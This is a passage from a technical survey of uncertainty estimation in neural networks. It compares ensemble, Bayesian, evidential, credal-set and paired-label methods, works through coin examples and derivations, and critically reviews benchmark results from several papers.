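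*Feature-density and distance methods* ignore the output and look inside the network. After ordinary training, one runs the training data through the network again, records the activations of a late layer, and fits a simple density to them, such as a normal distribution for each class. For a new input with activations $z$, a common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre $\mu$,

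$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where the covariance $\Sigma$ makes a step count for more in directions in which the training data hardly vary. The cost beyond a normal prediction is small.

Feature-density methods assume that unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar activations and that unfamiliar activations indicate epistemic uncertainty. Both assumptions can fail. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to preserve features that would distinguish a cactus, so its activations for a cactus may resemble those for a cat. A model can also be certain about an input unlike any it has seen. Osband and colleagues give the example of an unknown reward that is linear in $d$ features. An agent that measures its uncertainty by the density of past data has to cover the space, which takes a number of trials that grows as $1/\epsilon^d$ for a spacing of $\epsilon$. An agent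 that reasons about the unknown coefficients needs a number roughly proportional to $d$. For ten features and a spacing of 0.1, the difference is on the order of ten billion trials against ten. Their argument concerns densities over raw states. Features learned from the task should do better, since they discard some irrelevant variation, but a density fitted to them still does not show which coefficients remain unknown.

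*Direct prediction of excess error*, the method of Lahlou and colleagues, estimates how much a predictor's expected loss at an input exceeds that of the best possible predictor. An epistemic estimate should ideally track this excess. After training the main network, one trains a second network to predict the main network's loss from the input, using data that the main network did not train on. Subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric part from the predicted loss gives the epistemic estimate. For example, if the second network predicts a squared error of 1.5 at an input where the noise variance is 1, the epistemic estimate is 0.5.

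Error prediction is the only method here that can detect a wrong class of models. The ensemble of straight lines fitted to $y = x^2$ had an epistemic estimate of zero, but its squared error at $x = 1$ is $(1 - 1/3)^2 \approx 0.44$, and an error predictor could learn that. To count this error as epistemic, the user needs separate evidence that the data are free of noise, for example from measuring the same input twice. A noise estimate taken from the straight-line model would already count the error as noise. The second network must also predict errors correctly at inputs unlike those it was trained on, which was also the first network's difficulty.

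### Costs and assumptions

The table lists training in multiples of one ordinary training run. $M$ is the number of ensemble members, and $S$ is the number of samples drawn per prediction.

| Method | Training | Each new input | Assumption behind the epistemic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Up to tens of millions of passes over the data | $S$ passes | The prior is sensible and the chains have converged |
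| Variational inference | About one run, with twice the parameters | $S$ passes | One simple distribution, usually with independent weights, fits the posterior |
| Laplace approximation | One run plus the curvature | $S$ passes, or a formula | The posterior is close to normal around one peak |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run, plus a search if the rate is not learned | $S$ passes | Random masks mimic the posterior, and the rate falls as data grow |
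| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | $M$ passes | Different starting weights lead to different predictions away from the data |
| Bootstrap ensemble | $M$ runs | $M$ passes | Resampling the data shows what a fresh dataset would change |
| Randomised priors | $M$ runs | $M$ passes through two networks | The fixed networks have a suitable scale, and training cancels them only near the data |
| Evidential network | One run | One pass | The loss makes the reported evidence follow the real amount of data |
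| Random-set network | One run, plus a choice of sets | One pass | Scores on sets of classes reflect missing knowledge |
| Feature density or distance | One run plus a density fit | One pass | Unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, and unfamiliar means uncertain |
| Excess-error prediction | One run, held-out data and a second network | Two passes, plus a noise estimate | Errors are predictable at new inputs, and the noise estimate is right |

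## Mathematical results on the definitions and the estimates

Even if a forecaster had the exact posterior, with no approximation error, the mutual information score could be far from the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove. This gap between the definition and the quantity people want appears even in the example of a single coin.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* starts from a decision. Someone must choose an action $a$ without knowing $z$, and will then pay a loss $\ell(a,z)$. Given beliefs $p$ about $z$, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest expected loss is the uncertainty:

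$$h[p] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

If the action is a guess at a number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. If the action is a full set of probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the best report is $p$ itself, and its expected loss is the entropy. If the action is to name one outcome and the loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 otherwise, the best choice is the most likely outcome, and its expected loss is 1 minus the largest probability. For a coin with a 90% chance of heads (counting heads as 1 and tails as 0), the three uncertainties are 0.09, 0.47 bits and 0.10. The decision therefore determines whether variance, entropy or another measure is the right one to use.

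*Reducible* uncertainty is then the expected fall in $h$ after further data. With $n$ observations so far and $m$ to come, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_n] - h[p_{n+m}]\big],$$

where the average is over the data that the world would really supply. Letting $m$ grow without limit splits today's uncertainty into a part that will go and a part that will stay. The definition applies to any procedure that turns data into predictions, with or without a distribution over weights.

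It also requires a rule for gathering the data. If the robot with two corridors always takes the old one, its uncertainty about the new one will never fall, so that uncertainty is irreducible under this policy, though it would be reducible under a policy that tries both. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that this dependence disappears only if the model class contains the truth, the updating is exact, and the policy samples densely from all inputs.

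### What the mutual information score estimates

In the earlier example of the stranger's coin, belief is spread evenly over the chance of heads $\alpha$, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and the epistemic score is about 0.28 bits. As the number of tosses grows without limit, the forecaster learns $\alpha$ and the entropy of the forecast approaches the coin's entropy, $H(\alpha)$. The actual long-run reduction in entropy is therefore $1 - H(\alpha)$, which is 1 bit for a two-headed coin and 0 for a fair coin.

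The score of 0.28 is the average of these falls over all the coins the forecaster considers possible. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove more generally that if further data would eventually single out one setting of the model's parameters, the mutual information score is a *Bayes estimator* of the long-run fall. This means it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error under the forecaster's current beliefs, though it can still be far off. Under the even belief, the possible falls have a standard deviation of 0.27 bits, about as large as the estimate. The score is roughly right for a coin that lands heads 20% or 80% of the time and wrong for most others.

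The table gives values, in bits, for the forecaster as heads come up. The third column is the information about $\alpha$ that the next toss would give on average if the coin were really fair.

| Tosses seen | Score | Gain from next toss, fair coin | Long-run fall, fair coin | Long-run fall, two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One head | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
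| Ten heads | 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.59 | 0.41 |

Some entries are negative because a run of heads from a fair coin misleads the forecaster, and later tosses restore the forecaster's uncertainty. The score can never be negative, so it can't predict this increase in uncertainty.

Bickford Smith and colleagues ran a similar comparison by simulation, using models simple enough for exact inference. One model learned the bias of a fair coin, and the other learned the mean and variance of a normal distribution. They used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. With few observations, the score was a poor estimate of the long-run fall, but the error shrank as data accumulated. The score was closer to the information gained from the next observation, as in the table. Because inference was exact, approximation can't explain the error. The score depends on future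 data simulated by the model, and those simulations are poor when the model has learned from few observations.

This may explain why the score helps to choose training data. Active learning requests a few labels at a time, so the short-run gain matters most.

In active-learning comparisons reported by Bickford Smith and colleagues, total entropy estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty better than mutual information did, but choosing data by mutual information produced more accurate models. They don't claim that this always holds, and they add that choosing data for what it reveals about predictions, rather than parameters, can work even better.

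None of these quantities measures the model's error. After ten heads from a fair coin, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 11/12, and its predicted log loss is 0.41 bits per toss. The true expected loss is 1.86 bits, of which 1 bit is unavoidable and 0.86 bits are excess error. This excess can't be computed from the forecaster's beliefs alone, so measuring it requires comparing the forecasts with new tosses.

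### Which properties the entropy measures lack

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed properties that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have, then checked whether the entropy formulas satisfy them.

| Required property | Entropy formulas |
|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | Hold |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all belief sits on one distribution | Hold |
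| Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the even belief | Epistemic score fails |
| Both rise when belief spreads out around the same average | Total stays the same |
| Aleatoric and total uncertainty rise when belief shifts towards the centre | No violation reported |
| Epistemic uncertainty stays the same when belief shifts without changing shape | Epistemic score fails |

The failure on the third property is the most striking. A forecaster with the even belief, who supposedly knows nothing, scores 0.28 bits. A forecaster who has ruled out every coin except a two-headed one and a two-tailed one scores 1 bit, the maximum. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

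The measure does violate the last property, but by less than the paper reports. The paper compares a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 with one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, and gives scores of 0.04 and 0.08. The formula actually gives 0.039 and 0.043. Even moving the belief to the range from 0.6 to 1 raises the score only to 0.068.

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that the epistemic score violates the fourth property, but this appears to be a mistake. Spreading a belief around a fixed average leaves the total uncertainty unchanged but lowers the average entropy, because entropy is strictly concave. The epistemic score is the difference between the two, so it must rise.

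The third and fourth properties are incompatible in their strict forms. If we replace each coin of bias $\alpha$ in the even belief with one that is two-headed with probability $\alpha$ and two-tailed otherwise, the average forecast is still one half, but the belief is more spread out. The fourth property then requires the new belief to have higher epistemic uncertainty than the even belief, while the third requires the even belief to have the highest. No measure can satisfy both, so whether the score's failure on the third property is a flaw depends partly on what "epistemic" should mean.

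Their objection to adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to get the total is harder to dismiss. At the start of learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use a scale from 0 to 1, subtraction leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of 0, however random the outcome is. Total minus epistemic uncertainty could then be at best a lower bound on the true randomness, rising towards it as data arrive. A defender can reply that the aleatoric term in the entropy formula is only the model's current estimate, so the sum is a valid identity. But then readers should not treat that term as a property of the data. For the fair coin after ten heads, the term is 0.36 bits, while the coin's own entropy is 1 bit.

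Wimmer and colleagues tested trained networks for the same problem, using ten-member ensembles and Laplace approximations on two image datasets, with three runs each. As they increased the training data from 1% to 100%, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases, although the images were no less ambiguous. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply and the aleatoric estimate rose, while the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. When networks trained on rectangles were shown polygons, the Laplace approximation attributed nearly all of the added uncertainty to the epistemic part, while the ensemble divided it between the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Because the two methods disagreed under the same formula, these experiments can't show whether the measure or the posterior is at fault. Despite the criticism, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty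 Quantification* (2024) still describes the entropy approach as arguably the most common.

### Why single labels cannot teach a network its own ignorance

Evidential networks are meant to learn a second-order distribution from ordinary labels by minimising a loss. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the usual losses do not meet two requirements: the uncertainty that the network reports should fall, on average, as the sample grows, and its output should converge to the true distribution as the sample size goes to infinity.

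The simplest loss averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. For a fair coin, the expected log loss is 1 bit if the report puts all belief on one half, and $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ bits if it spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1. Spreading belief always raises the expected loss because the ordinary loss is convex. The network therefore minimizes the loss by reporting complete certainty at any sample size. For example, after a single head, its best report is that the coin is certainly two-headed.

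The standard remedy adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the KL divergence between the report and the even distribution. For a coin and the log loss (in natural units), the best report has a formula. If a fraction $f$ of the tosses were heads, it is a beta distribution with parameters

$$1 + \frac{f}{\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \frac{1-f}{\lambda}.$$

The formula does not include the number of tosses $n$. With $\lambda = 1$ and half the tosses heads, the reported distribution has a standard deviation of 0.25 whether there were ten tosses or ten million, compared with 0.29 for the uniform distribution. Bayes' rule gives the parameters $1 + nf$ and $1 + n(1-f)$, which is the same formula with $\lambda = 1/n$. So the network is right only if someone sets $\lambda$ according to how many relevant observations it has. In a real problem, that number varies by input, and it is much of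 what the epistemic estimate was supposed to reveal.

Bengs and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a large $\lambda$ keeps the report from ever converging and a small one makes it certain from the start. They acknowledge that some values of $\lambda$ may fall between these two ranges. Their simulations give weaker support than the theorems. With a tiny penalty, the reported distribution had zero entropy at every sample size, as predicted. With larger penalties, the entropy fell steadily as tosses accumulated, and multiplying both $\lambda$ and the sample size by ten left it almost unchanged. One would expect this pattern from a single penalty for the whole dataset, but the theorems concern a penalty on every example.

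Could some cleverer loss work? Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that none can. The core of the matter fits in a few lines. Suppose a forecaster's true belief is $Q$ and it reports $\hat Q$. Whatever the loss $L$, the forecaster expects to pay

$$\sum_y \bar p_Q(y)\, L(\hat Q, y),$$

where $\bar p_Q$ is the average prediction under $Q$. The even belief and the belief in two extreme coins have the same average, so every report has the same expected cost under both. If honesty were the uniquely cheapest report for one of them, it would make lying the cheapest report for the other. No loss on single labels can therefore reward honest second-order reports over all others.

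Bengs and colleagues word their theorems more strongly than this, claiming that under certain conditions no loss is even *proper*. A loss is proper if an honest report never has a higher expected loss than another. The squared error of the average prediction seems to be a counterexample to the classification theorem, since it is proper and meets the first set of conditions. But it gives no reason to prefer an honest report to any other with the same average. So the practical conclusion still holds, and they state it in terms of *strictly* proper losses, for which the honest report has to be the only best one.

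They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and involve a prior. This follows if each input has only one label, but not if each input can have more than one.

### Paired labels

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second given the first. If the model has already learned the true distribution, the first answer doesn't change its prediction. Otherwise, the first answer helps predict the second, and the size of the change in the prediction shows how much the model had left to learn about the distribution.

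For an answer $y$ to an input $x$, their estimate of epistemic variance is

$$\hat V(y \mid x) = \hat p(y \mid x)\,\big(\hat p(y \mid y, x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat p(y \mid y, x)$ is the probability of a second $y$ after a first. Consider three bags of coins, where the model can't tell the coins in a bag apart and each coin gets two tosses.

| Coins in the bag | Chance of heads | Chance of heads after a head | Epistemic variance |
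|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Every bias equally common | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/12 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |

The three bags give the same distribution for a single toss but different distributions for pairs of tosses. The last column equals the variance of $\alpha$ in each bag. Two labels are enough to determine this variance, but determining the finer shape of the second-order distribution would require more labels.

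Johnson and colleagues prove that this works in general. A model is *calibrated* on pairs if, among inputs that it treats alike, each pair of answers turns up as often as the model predicts. They show that this is equivalent to giving the correct mean and covariance of the true probabilities within each such group. Ordinary training on pairs pushes a model towards calibration, and the variance from a calibrated model limits how often its prediction can be far from the true probability. With a variance of 0.0001, for example, Chebyshev's inequality puts the true probability within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 99% of the inputs in the group.

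The proof's main advantage over a posterior is that it doesn't assume the model class contains the truth. In a demonstration on a curve with both slow and fast variation, an ensemble and a Gaussian process gave low uncertainty estimates in a region that they fitted badly, even with plenty of data. A pair model's variance estimate for the same curve matched its real error.

The guarantee holds only once the model is calibrated, which takes data. It is an average over inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover a cactus shown to a model trained on cats and dogs. The two answers must also be independent given the input. If the corridor robot makes two crossings a minute apart, the floor is either wet for both or dry for both. A robot that slips on the first crossing then always slips on the second, and the formula gives a variance of $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.09$. If the crossings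 are on unrelated days, it gives 0. Whether moisture counts as missing knowledge or as chance therefore depends on how the pairs are collected. Pairs are easy to collect when two people can label the same photograph, and harder when a robot would have to return to exactly the same state.

### What each camp counts as a good estimate

The coin example is a weaker objection to the **Bayesian** position than it may seem. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) summarises the view that epistemic uncertainty is a property of the posterior. If coins come from a bag in which every bias is equally common, the score of 0.28 bits is exactly right on average, and no other number chosen before the first toss would have a smaller expected squared error. The score can be wrong for a particular coin because the forecaster has no data on that coin yet. On this view, a good estimate is a correct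 calculation from a defensible prior and likelihood, and one could test it by drawing many problems from the prior and comparing the average fall with the average score.

The argument depends heavily on the prior and the model class. Before any toss, replacing the even prior with Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice when there is no information, raises the score from 0.28 to 0.44 bits. If the model class is wrong, the posterior can concentrate on a bad answer, as it did when straight lines were fitted to a parabola. Jiménez and colleagues make a related point about bias, which second-order methods mostly leave out.

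Advocates of **credal sets** think the problem is using a single distribution to represent ignorance. A credal set is an unweighted set of probability distributions. For a coin known to be fair, the set contains only $\alpha = 1/2$. For the stranger's coin it can contain every value from 0 to 1, and the width of the range represents the ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues, who include Hüllermeier, observe that someone who knows nothing about the bias can conclude only that the coin's entropy is between 0 and 1 bit. Averaging to 0.72 makes sense for someone who knows that all biases are equally common, but much less sense for someone who knows nothing about the bias.

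In the position paper *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) make the case with a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 if the deck is complete, but an unknown deck may have jokers, duplicates or missing cards. A Bayesian must still spread a fixed amount of belief over the possible decks. Evidence sometimes supports a group of outcomes without favouring any member, and a random set can record this directly, while a probability distribution has to divide the support among the members. They also object that supposedly uninformative priors depend on how the parameters are written. This is true of uniform priors, but they name Jeffreys' prior, which is designed not to change in this way.

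A credal set requires a rule for shrinking as data arrive, and choosing that rule is much like choosing a prior. For example, the set can contain every beta prior that is worth two imaginary tosses. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the forecast probabilities of heads then range from $k/(n+2)$ to $(k+2)/(n+2)$. This range is 0 to 1 before any tosses and 0.83 to 1 after ten heads in ten tosses. With four imaginary tosses, the range after ten heads would be 0.71 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues concede that splitting uncertainty into parts does not necessarily become simpler in such frameworks.

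A good credal estimate should be close to the truth and no wider than necessary. Manchingal scores an estimate by adding the distance between the set and the true label to a penalty on the set's size, with a weight that the user chooses. Using single labels causes a problem here too. For a fair coin, the correct set contains only the probability one half, which is some distance from both "heads" and "tails", whereas the set of all probabilities contains both labels. If distance is measured to the nearest member of the set and the penalty is small, the set of all probabilities scores better than the correct set.

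Bickford Smith and colleagues propose dropping the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They count four quantities that researchers have called aleatoric: the entropy left after endless data, the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, and the average entropy of the model's own predictions. Researchers have used "epistemic" for the long-run fall in entropy, the entropy of the parameters and the mutual information score. Two terms are too few to distinguish these quantities, and some papers have proved a result about one and wrongly claimed it for another. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest specifying the decision, the loss and the source of future data, then estimating the expected fall in uncertainty after a realistic number of further observations. A good estimate leads to choices, such as which data to acquire or which model to keep, that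 turn out well when checked against real-world outcomes.

Their own account still divides uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, so their objection is mainly to the vocabulary and to the habit of reading the two parts off a formula. The robot choosing between corridors still needs the distinction in some form. The new account also depends on a model. The expected fall is an average over future data, and an agent that has not yet seen those data has to simulate them with the same model whose reducible uncertainty it is trying to measure.

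## Experiments in which the true uncertainty is known

A labelled dataset usually has only one outcome for each input, which reveals little about that outcome's probability. The corridor robot without a moisture sensor forecasts a 10% chance of slipping on every crossing, and its log loss averages 0.47 bits. Suppose the robot gets the sensor, but its model hasn't learned to use the reading and still forecasts 10%. The record of forecasts and slips looks the same as before, but the whole loss is now excess error, because a better model could predict every slip. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that log loss is the sum of the forecast's error and the task's randomness, and that a test set gives only this sum.

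Checking calibration doesn't distinguish the robot with the sensor from the robot without it. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and the robot passes that test in both cases. Estimates of calibration error can also be wrong. Dai and colleagues built tasks with known probabilities and used sampled labels to compute a standard measure of calibration error within subgroups. In two of their three tasks, the measured error was above zero even for forecasts that matched the true probabilities exactly.

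Epistemic estimates are even harder to check because they concern how far the model may be from the truth. Checking them requires either the true distribution or a way to see how the model would have turned out with other data. Most researchers have tested these estimates indirectly, by using them to detect unfamiliar inputs, choose data to label, or decide when to decline a prediction. Jiménez and colleagues object that a method can do well at these tasks for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. A more direct test requires data that is simulated, altered in a controlled way, or labelled many times.

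### Retraining on simulated datasets

Jiménez and colleagues simulate data from the curve

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $x^4$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$ the curve goes through more than seven full waves with very little noise. Further right it is smooth, and the noise grows until its standard deviation reaches 1. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore be high on the left, and aleatoric uncertainty high on the right.

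Because they can draw new data, they can measure how much a trained network depends on its data and on its random seed. They draw 20 datasets and train 10 networks with different seeds on each. The *training-seed variance* is the average variance among networks that share a dataset, and the *dataset variance* is the variance of the 20 dataset averages. The two add up to a reference variance, by the same identity that splits aleatoric from epistemic variance in regression.

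The table compares this reference with the epistemic variance from several methods, averaged over test points and five runs.

| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
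| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble's 10 members are all trained on one dataset, so their disagreement can't include dataset variance. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that it captures only the training-seed variance, but their averages suggest that it misses part of that too. In their breakdown of the reference, seeds accounted for more than half of the variance at almost every point. The seed variance would then be at least 0.02 with 100 training points, but the ensemble's figure is 0.007. Jiménez and colleagues also write that every method they tested falls below the reference, but in their table three of the Bayesian methods are above it with 100 points, two of them by a factor of more than 50.

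A second experiment, on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, supports the conclusion about ensembles better. Because they could not draw new taxi data at will, Jiménez and colleagues split the training data into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the trip's duration. The differences they report imply a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from seeds and 0.0033 from datasets. The ensemble's disagreement was 0.0083, close to the seed part and about two thirds of the total. The dataset part may be smaller than 0.0033, because an average over five networks still contains a fifth of the seed variance, or about 0.002, which is counted in the dataset part unless one corrects for it.

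Dataset variance is the smaller component in both experiments, but it still matters for an ensemble's predictions. An ensemble predicts with the average of its members, and averaging reduces only the seed variance. With ten members, a seed variance of 0.0096 falls to about 0.001, while the dataset variance does not change. The members' disagreement therefore mostly measures seed variance, most of which averaging removes.

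### A shared error looks like noise

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the members share, and disagreement doesn't reveal one. Such an error turns up in the noise estimate, as it did for the straight lines fitted to a parabola, because training moves the predicted variance $\sigma^2$ towards the expected squared error of the predicted mean $\mu$. Let the true mean be $f$ and the true noise variance $s^2$, so that $y = f + \varepsilon$. Then

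$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mu + \varepsilon)^2\big] = (f-\mu)^2 + s^2 .$$

The cross term $2(f-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]$ vanishes because the noise has a mean of zero. If every member of an ensemble is wrong by 1 in the same direction and the true noise variance is 0.01, each one learns a variance of 1.01. The members agree with each other, so the epistemic estimate is 0, and the ensemble attributes to chance an error that a better model would remove. (The formula in the main text of the paper adds $s^2$ to the expected squared error of the observed outcome, which already includes it. That counts the noise twice and would give 1.02. The appendix has the correct version.)

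On the left side of the simulated curve, the networks smoothed over the fast waves, their noise estimate was far above the true noise, and their disagreement was low. More data did not correct the noise estimate there.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that no second-order method can include bias, because none has access to the truth. This is right about ensembles but too strong for an exact posterior. In the earlier problem with one unknown weight $w$, the best estimate after $n$ observations is their sum divided by $n+1$. Across fresh datasets, this estimate has a variance of $n/(n+1)^2$ and a bias, because the prior pulls it towards zero. The squared bias, averaged over the prior, is $1/(n+1)^2$. The variance and squared bias add up to $1/(n+1)$, which is the posterior variance. With one observation, the reference variance, which omits the bias, would be 0.25, while the correct epistemic variance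 is 0.5. With no data, every dataset is empty, so the reference variance would be 0 even though the forecaster knows nothing.

So an estimate above the reference is not necessarily wrong, and a Bayesian who trusts the prior should expect one. But this doesn't justify the largest figures in the table. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an epistemic variance of 2.1, yet the curve stays between −1 and 1, so even always predicting zero would give a squared error of at most 1. The runs were short, with 200 samples, so poor convergence could be the cause.

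### Predicting several outcomes at once

Simulation also allows a Bayesian test, which draws many problems from a known prior and checks whether a method's beliefs are right on average. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband et al., 2021) is a benchmark of this kind. A randomly generated neural network produces the labels for each classification problem. The program under test, called an agent, trains on some of the labels and then predicts others.

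The benchmark scores *joint* predictions as well as single ones. The forecast for a single toss is the same for the familiar coin and the stranger's, but the forecast for ten heads in a row is 1/1024 for the familiar coin and 1/11 for the stranger's. If ten heads come up, the log loss is 10 bits for a forecaster who is sure the coin is fair and 3.5 bits for one who forecast 1/11. A forecaster with a second-order distribution can therefore score better on sets of outcomes than one who is wrongly certain.

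*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, over ten random seeds, most of the tuned methods were statistically indistinguishable from one well-tuned ordinary network on single predictions, but the methods differed significantly on ten predictions at once. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ensembles needed randomised prior functions to do well when data were scarce, which fits the earlier argument that nothing makes the members of a plain ensemble disagree where they have no data. An *epinet* gave the best balance of accuracy and computation. It is a small network attached to an ordinary one, and it takes a random number as an extra input so that repeated runs give different predictions.

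In a bandit problem, where an agent learns the reward only of the action it takes, performance correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single ones. This is some of the best evidence that a second-order distribution is worth having, but the test conditions favoured it. Neural networks generated the data, so the networks under test belonged to roughly the right class and had little of the shared bias that Jiménez and colleagues found. Randomised priors also come from Osband's own earlier work. A joint score is an average over a whole problem, so it doesn't show whether the estimate at a particular input is right.

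### Changing the noise and the amount of data separately

The noise level of real images is unknown, but an experimenter can add noise or remove data. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) does each in a separate experiment. The first experiment trains models on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. As the amount of data grows, the epistemic estimate should fall and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same. The second shuffles the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples. As more labels are shuffled, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay the same.

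They combine the results in one number, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error. Each term uses the correlation $r$ between an estimate and the model's error rate as the experiment proceeds. With $a$ for the aleatoric and $e$ for the epistemic estimate,

$$\frac14\Big(|r_{a,\text{noise}}-1| + |r_{e,\text{size}}-1| + |r_{a,\text{size}}| + |r_{e,\text{noise}}|\Big).$$

A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. If a method reports total uncertainty as both estimates, all four correlations are 1 and its score is $(0+0+1+1)/4 = 0.5$. This method would get a perfect score on a test that used only the first two terms, which measure whether each estimate responds to its own kind of uncertainty.

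De Jong and colleagues tested four methods on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity, with five repetitions. The methods included DropConnect, which switches off single weights instead of whole units, and Flipout, a form of variational inference. They applied the entropy formulas and an alternative in which the network outputs a mean and a variance for each class score before turning the scores into probabilities.

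| Method | Entropy formulas, CIFAR-10 | Entropy formulas, average of four datasets | Class-score variances, average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipout | 0.312 | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.415 | 0.434 | 0.590 |
| DropConnect | 0.331 | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.295 | 0.460 | 0.729 |

The averages for the entropy formulas are closer to the score for no separation than to zero, and all four averages for the alternative are worse than that score. Flipout has the best (lowest) average, although the paper names deep ensembles as the best method, and deep ensembles rank last of the four on CIFAR-10. The entropy formulas do worse than the alternative in one condition, DropConnect on the brain recordings, which contradicts the paper's claim that they do better in every condition.

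Most of the error comes from the last two terms, which measure how much an estimate changes with the wrong kind of uncertainty. The clearest case is an ensemble trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its epistemic estimate had near-zero errors of 0.026 for dataset size and 0.015 for label noise. Its aleatoric estimate followed label noise closely but also changed with dataset size, where the error was 0.947. This suggests that a large ensemble can give a usable epistemic score, at least when averaged over a dataset, but that its estimate of noise is unreliable.

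Whether the aleatoric estimate rises or falls with more data seems to depend on how the networks are trained. In the CIFAR-10 experiments it usually rose, while Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. To avoid underfitting, de Jong and colleagues made more passes over smaller datasets, a hundred times as many at 1% of the data. Networks that see the same 500 images thousands of times can memorise them and become nearly certain, which probably explains the low aleatoric estimates on small datasets. When the team instead adapted an ensemble from networks already trained on ImageNet, the aleatoric estimate fell as the data grew. The epistemic estimate was tiny throughout. The three members had started from the same pretrained weights, so there was little to make them differ. The score was 0.545, against 0.332 for networks trained from scratch (0.415 in the paper's main table). Many applications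 start from pretrained networks, so results for networks trained from scratch may not apply to them.

Some papers, such as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), use a simpler test that counts a strong correlation between the two estimates as a failure. De Jong and colleagues show that this is a mistake if the true uncertainties are correlated, since good estimates must then be correlated too. Their own test has a similar weakness, because it treats added label noise as purely aleatoric. Noisy labels carry less information, so a model that learns from them should also have more epistemic uncertainty. In the one-weight problem with nine observations, raising the noise variance from 1 to 9 raises the posterior variance from 0.1 to 0.5. Even exact Bayesian inference would therefore fail the fourth term of the test. The effect shrinks with more data, which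 may partly explain why the ImageNet ensemble did so well on that term.

### Estimates that shrink as networks grow

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) describes cases in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty collapse as the model grows. One might expect a larger network's epistemic uncertainty to be at least as large as a smaller one's, because it can fit the same data in more ways.

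They found a related problem when training data is scarce. They trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and measured the average epistemic uncertainty on test images. With a thousand images or more, it fell as the data grew, as it should. Below a thousand, it rose as the data grew. The scores for correctly and incorrectly classified images also became hard to tell apart, so the estimate was of little use when the models had the most left to learn. This doesn't contradict the results of de Jong and colleagues, because their two smallest CIFAR-10 subsets had 500 and 2,500 images, and only the first is in the range where the problem occurs.

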